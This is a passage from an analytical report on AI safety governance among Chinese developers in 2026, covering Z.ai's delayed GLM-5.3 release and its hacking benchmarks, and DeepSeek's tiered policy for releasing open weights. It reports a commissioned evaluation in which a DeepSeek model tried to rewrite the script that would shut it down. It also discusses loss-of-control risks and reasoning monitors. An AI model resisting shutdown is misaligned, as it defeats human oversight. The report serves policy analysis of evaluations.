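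Testing by Chinese institutions, which a count of company disclosures might miss, could fill some of the gap. CAICT runs safety evaluations in which AIIA members take part. An earlier review of three Chinese safety evaluations found CAICT's easily the best for regular updates, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. But the published results have become narrower. The first round, in April 2024, looked at whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. An update in May 2025 reported only on hallucination, meaning false or unfaithful output, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Hallucination results are useful to customers, but they don't help anyone judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

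The published figures from SemiAnalysis can't show that Chinese developers disclose less than their competitors, because there are no comparable figures for American or European companies. The institute's risk-assessment grades are better evidence for that, although they cover only three Chinese companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for tests they had documented, while the Chinese companies gave reviewers little to assess.

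### Western standards and Chinese rules

An index that rewards public documents will favour companies from places where publishing them is normal. Chinese developers deal with regulators before launch, and much of what they show those regulators stays private. The Future of Life Institute tried to correct for this by giving its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each area. It said it wanted reviewers to avoid assumptions based on American and European practice, which relies more on self-governance and public documentation.

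Some of the indicators still fit Western companies better. One is whether a company has reported to a G7 transparency scheme, though the institute notes that the three Chinese companies aren't based in a G7 country. Another is whether a company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. At least one indicator favours Z.ai. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, was the only one of the nine companies' chief executives to have signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

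These choices probably have little effect on the overall score. The G7 and EU indicators are two of the ten in information sharing, where Z.ai received a D. Raising that grade to a C- would increase its overall score by about 0.12 to roughly 1.0, or half of Google DeepMind's. The larger gaps are in areas such as risk assessment, where the reviewers wanted evidence that would be relevant in any country.

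In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers had commended Chinese firms for practices their government requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. It thought that these requirements, along with voluntary national standards for managing risk, gave the firms a stronger baseline of accountability than Western companies had on some indicators. But in July 2026 it wrote that the ratings of all three companies largely reflected the regulatory environment and not "independent safety leadership".

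Both judgements are reasonable. Incident reports benefit the public even when the law requires them. But obeying the law isn't evidence that a company has kept a voluntary promise, and the laws mostly address other dangers. The incident rule in the Interim Measures, for example, covers unlawful content and misuse by users, and the institute points out that it has no direct connection to catastrophic risks. Reviewers also criticised the idea of leaving the most serious risks entirely to government guidance, calling it "complete passivity".

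Z.ai told the institute that it had an internal plan for ensuring that the general AI it hopes to build stays controllable and beneficial, but was keeping it private because the field was changing quickly and there were still "many uncertainties surrounding the relevant solutions". This is a fair description of the field, but it is a better reason to expect a plan to change than to withhold it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published frameworks despite the uncertainty and then revised them, reaching versions 3.1 and 3.2 respectively by April 2026.

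### The American companies' retreat

Some of those revisions weakened the promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its binding commitment to pause if it couldn't make a model safe. It substituted recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to what competitors release, provided that it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, and its safeguards remain more protective than its competitors'. The Future of Life Institute reported that Google DeepMind had effectively dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had also weakened its commitments. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's decision had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

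These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous, because that promise has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. A Chinese company could reasonably ask why it should publish a promise to stop when the American companies that invented such promises are making theirs conditional.

However, the American companies published frameworks and then weakened an important part of them, whereas Z.ai and Mistral never published one. The reviewers could see that Anthropic had weakened its policy because they could compare the old and new versions. If Z.ai changed its internal threshold between GLM-5 and GLM-5.2, nobody outside the company, except perhaps a regulator, would know.

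## Release rules at Z.ai and DeepSeek, August to December 2026

Z.ai had not published a safety framework by mid-2026, so when it built a model that was unusually good at hacking, outsiders had no written rules to judge its actions by. DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, published such rules in December.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

On Friday 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safety controls. Selected security partners would try the model first, in controlled settings. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it practise cyber tasks.

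Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find known flaws in source code and confirm them by triggering errors. That is about level with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (83.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%) in Z.ai's tests, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. On ExploitBench, where a model has to attack hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5 and 76.5% for Sol. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored 24.4%, and the article says Z.ai had not set out to more than double that score.

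Z.ai doesn't seem to have tied the delay to a written threshold. In its announcement, which Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes, Z.ai refers to "clear dual-use risks" and says it will publish the weights once "the necessary safety evaluations and release preparations are complete". It promises to finish the tests but doesn't say what result would have stopped the release. Z.ai also announced the two-week schedule before its partners could have reported much, which suggests that it expected to release the weights. GLM-5.3 may have come close to the internal threshold implied by the company's survey answers, but outsiders can't tell.

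Z.ai released the weights at the end of August. It does not appear to have published what the partners tested, what they found or whether it changed the model as a result. The delay may have served mainly to give defenders a head start. Z.ai said that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the total were critical or high-severity. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. A head start has some value even if the model stays the same, but two weeks is a short time to fix widely used software and get people to install the fixes.

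The restrictions during those two weeks were also looser than the announcement suggests. Interconnects reported that subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could use GLM-5.3 on the day of the announcement. Z.ai could still watch for misuse on its own platform, using a classifier that screens requests and a system that monitors the model's written reasoning. It acknowledged that it would lose this control once the weights were public.

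Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while it was still holding back the main model. Flash has 320 billion parameters to the main model's 753 billion, and had been circulating anonymously under the name Ox Alpha. It is unclear whether the security partners also examined Flash. If they didn't, Z.ai was applying its caution only to the main model.

GLM-5.3's licence probably adds little protection. Z.ai had not announced the terms at launch, but it released both GLM-5.2 and Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the software if they keep the copyright notice. The same licence would not require GLM-5.3's users to keep the model's safeguards or avoid cyberattacks, and criminals would be unlikely to obey such a requirement anyway.

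Even so, the delay was a disadvantage for Z.ai. Interconnects estimates that the company usually releases a finished model within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and thinks this speed is the largest reason that Chinese developers keep up. The American companies have placed a longer-lasting restriction on their best hacking models, which organisations must register to use. Three days after the GLM-5.3 announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but the concern is reasonable. The most reassuring evidence against it is a July test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by American and British government institutes. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest closed models averaged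 20 with their safeguards off. However, Kimi K3 scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, so the result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3.

### What DeepSeek's policy covers

In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its systems for frontier risks. The scope and timing of the evaluation remained unknown, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore nonprofit, contrasted this discretion with American companies, which publish risk reports partly to raise money.

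On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its systemic risk management policy in the Transparency Center on its website. The full policy is internal. DeepSeek uses "systemic risk" and "frontier risk" interchangeably. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) reports that the policy focuses on dangers from powerful capabilities that people can use for good or harm.

The policy names four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The first two are familiar from other frameworks. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to change people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. According to 赵's Beijing News report, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), DeepSeek includes under this heading models that copy or improve themselves,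 seek power, or resist changes to their goals.

Before a release, evaluators assess what the model can do in each area, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. There is a difference between a model that can deceive people but rarely does and one that does so readily. It matters more for loss of control, where much depends on how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to cause harm, than for cyberattacks, where an attacker supplies the intent.

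DeepSeek offers models through its website and programming interface (API), and as downloadable weights. It now requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights. If a model is intended for download, evaluators also have to test it without the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own servers.

An outside evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 was published a week earlier. DeepSeek had commissioned it from Concordia AI, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. In one test, the model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that it did so 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. Testing only the hosted service would have made the downloadable model look considerably safer than it was.

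News reports on the policy do not mention the harder test that open weights call for, on copies retrained to stop refusing dangerous requests.

### Three tiers, measured against other models

DeepSeek sorts each model it plans to release into one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models, which people can use only through a company's service. It compares them separately on each of the four risks. A model with mediocre overall scores could still be among the best in the world at cyberattacks, for example, which an average would hide.

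| Tier | Ability in a given risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the closed frontier | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

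The red-line analysis assesses how close the remaining risk comes to a level that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. If a model reaches L3 in even one area, DeepSeek keeps the weights private by default, unless the analysis finds that the risk is far enough below that level and DeepSeek records this internally. In any tier, DeepSeek commits not to go ahead if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. It can then pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

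DeepSeek's new AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) says they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of the teams that release them. The committee does not have this independence, because some of its members work on the products whose release it must approve.

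In Z.ai's comparison for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on ExploitBench was Kimi K3, at 32.2%, and the leading closed models scored above 76%. Suppose DeepSeek's policy had been in force in mid-August 2026 and its evaluators had used ExploitBench to measure cyber skill. An unreleased DeepSeek model scoring 45% would have been L2, so it would have needed a red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

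Two weeks later Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%. DeepSeek's model would then have been weaker than the best open model and would have dropped to L1. If it was also L1 in the other three areas, DeepSeek could have released it under its standard procedure, although the model's hacking ability had not changed.

GLM-5.3 would have been hard to classify. Its CyberGym score, slightly above those of the leading closed models, suggests L3, but its ExploitBench score, far below theirs, suggests L2. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, so the choice of test could decide whether such a model needs a documented safety margin.

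### What a relative scale gains and loses

There is a good argument for comparing models with each other. If people can already download a model that is better at hacking, withholding a weaker one prevents little harm and denies researchers and defenders its benefits. Comparison is also easier than setting a fixed threshold, which requires working out what test score corresponds to a serious real-world danger, and the scale doesn't go out of date as models improve. Because the reference models are public, outsiders can run the same tests and judge for themselves which tier a released model belonged in.

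The main weakness of DeepSeek's scale is that the company's requirements depend on its least careful competitor. If another company recklessly releases a model, every slightly weaker model moves down to L1. If several developers adopted the same scale, one could approve an L2 model after a careful review, and the others could then release models nearly as strong without one. With a fixed threshold, a model that was too dangerous would stay above the threshold regardless of what other companies had released.

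The argument that a weaker model adds little risk also depends on the stronger one being equally easy to use. GLM-5.3 has about a third as many parameters as Kimi K3, and Interconnects notes that models with advanced hacking skills are getting smaller and easier to modify and run. A model that was slightly worse than the best open one but much cheaper to run would be L1 on DeepSeek's scale, yet it could let many more people use those skills.

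The threshold for L3, the top level of DeepSeek's scale, rises as the best closed models improve. If American companies speed up, DeepSeek can go further before its strictest rule applies. They could also slow down, in which case DeepSeek would reach L3 sooner and at a lower level of capability. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to allow more time for safety work.

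DeepSeek's tiers determine how closely it examines a model, but they set no fixed limit on danger. The red-line analysis is meant to set that limit by determining whether a model is too dangerous to release, regardless of what competitors have done. It would do this well if it applied to every model, but the policy requires it only for L2 and L3. For L1 models, the protection against a steadily rising level of danger is the standard assessment.

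### The red lines and where they come from

ChinaTechNews reports that the policy refers to red-line categories from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The 2025 commitments framework had not asked companies to adopt the first version, published in July 2025. Sixteen months later, one of the most prominent AIIA signatories has voluntarily adopted part of the second version.

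It is less clear how much DeepSeek has adopted. Its staff can use a list of categories to identify which outcomes to worry about, but to decide whether a model is too close to one of them, they also need a test and a level of performance that counts as too close. DeepSeek has not published such numerical limits. Two careful evaluators who agree on a red line could still disagree about whether a model is far enough from it.

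Concordia AI co-wrote the framework and also tested DeepSeek's model under a commission from the company. It published an unflattering result about DeepSeek, which counts in its favour. Its regular monitoring of frontier models could also provide a check that DeepSeek doesn't control. In August, Concordia AI announced that several models had crossed a key threshold on its monitoring platform. A second evaluator that had no part in writing the framework would still strengthen the evidence.

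### How the policy compares with Seoul

DeepSeek has published a safety framework, which is the main thing that Seoul signatories promised to do. In it, DeepSeek names the risks, describes how it tests for them, assigns responsibility to a committee and says that it will withhold a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The framework's separate treatment of open weights goes further than the Seoul text.

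The thresholds are the weakest part by the standards of the Seoul commitments, under which outsiders should be able to tell whether a model has passed one. The boundaries between DeepSeek's tiers are fairly easy to assess, but they only determine how much scrutiny a model gets. The red lines, which determine whether DeepSeek may release a model, are much vaguer.

Under the Seoul commitments, companies should also not *develop* a model whose risks they cannot keep below the threshold. DeepSeek's policy covers a model's whole life, but the measures described in news reports all concern its release. OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, according to 刘's article. Blocking a release addresses the risk that outsiders will misuse a model, but it would come too late if the model escaped DeepSeek's control during training or testing.

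### Whether anyone could tell

Some of DeepSeek's promises will be easy to check. It says it will publish a model card, a short document describing the model, with every general-purpose model it releases. The card is supposed to list the risks the company evaluated and explain why it decided to release the model. If DeepSeek releases its next general-purpose model without a card, it will have publicly broken that promise. If the card gives a tier for each risk, other researchers can compare those tiers with their own results.

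The most important decisions, those about the models most likely to be dangerous, will be harder to check. DeepSeek does not commit to publishing the full analysis behind an L3 safety margin, so a reader might learn only that the committee found the margin sufficient. Outsiders also cannot see whether the evaluators were really independent or how the committee voted. DeepSeek has a fair reason to withhold some details, since describing exactly how a model helps with a pathogen could itself be harmful. It could show the analysis to an outside evaluator, who would publish a conclusion without those details.

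Liu doubts that companies will follow their own safety rules strictly when those rules conflict with commercial interests. The conflict could be sharp for DeepSeek because open weights are central to its reputation. An L3 model would by definition match the best closed models in at least one area, so the rule could restrict the releases that would attract the most attention. No outside body enforces the policy, and DeepSeek can rewrite it.

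The Chinese government could impose such rules on all companies, but it has not settled how far to restrict open weights. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called in a July 2026 speech for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. DeepSeek's policy fits both aims, since it reaffirms the company's commitment to open weights but leaves room to keep a particular model private.

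### Other companies

Other Chinese developers made smaller changes that autumn. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department and, two weeks later, that Moonshot had restricted the use of Kimi for cyber offence. Moonshot's step is the more concrete of the two, and it is notable because the company had signed neither the Seoul nor the AIIA commitments. However, limits on its hosted service would not apply to downloaded copies of Kimi.

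Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax do not appear to have published anything comparable to DeepSeek's policy, and they have continued to release models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) appeared on 4 December, the day after DeepSeek published its rules, alongside news that Alibaba had released open weights for a Qwen4 model and MiniMax had launched its new flagship, M4.
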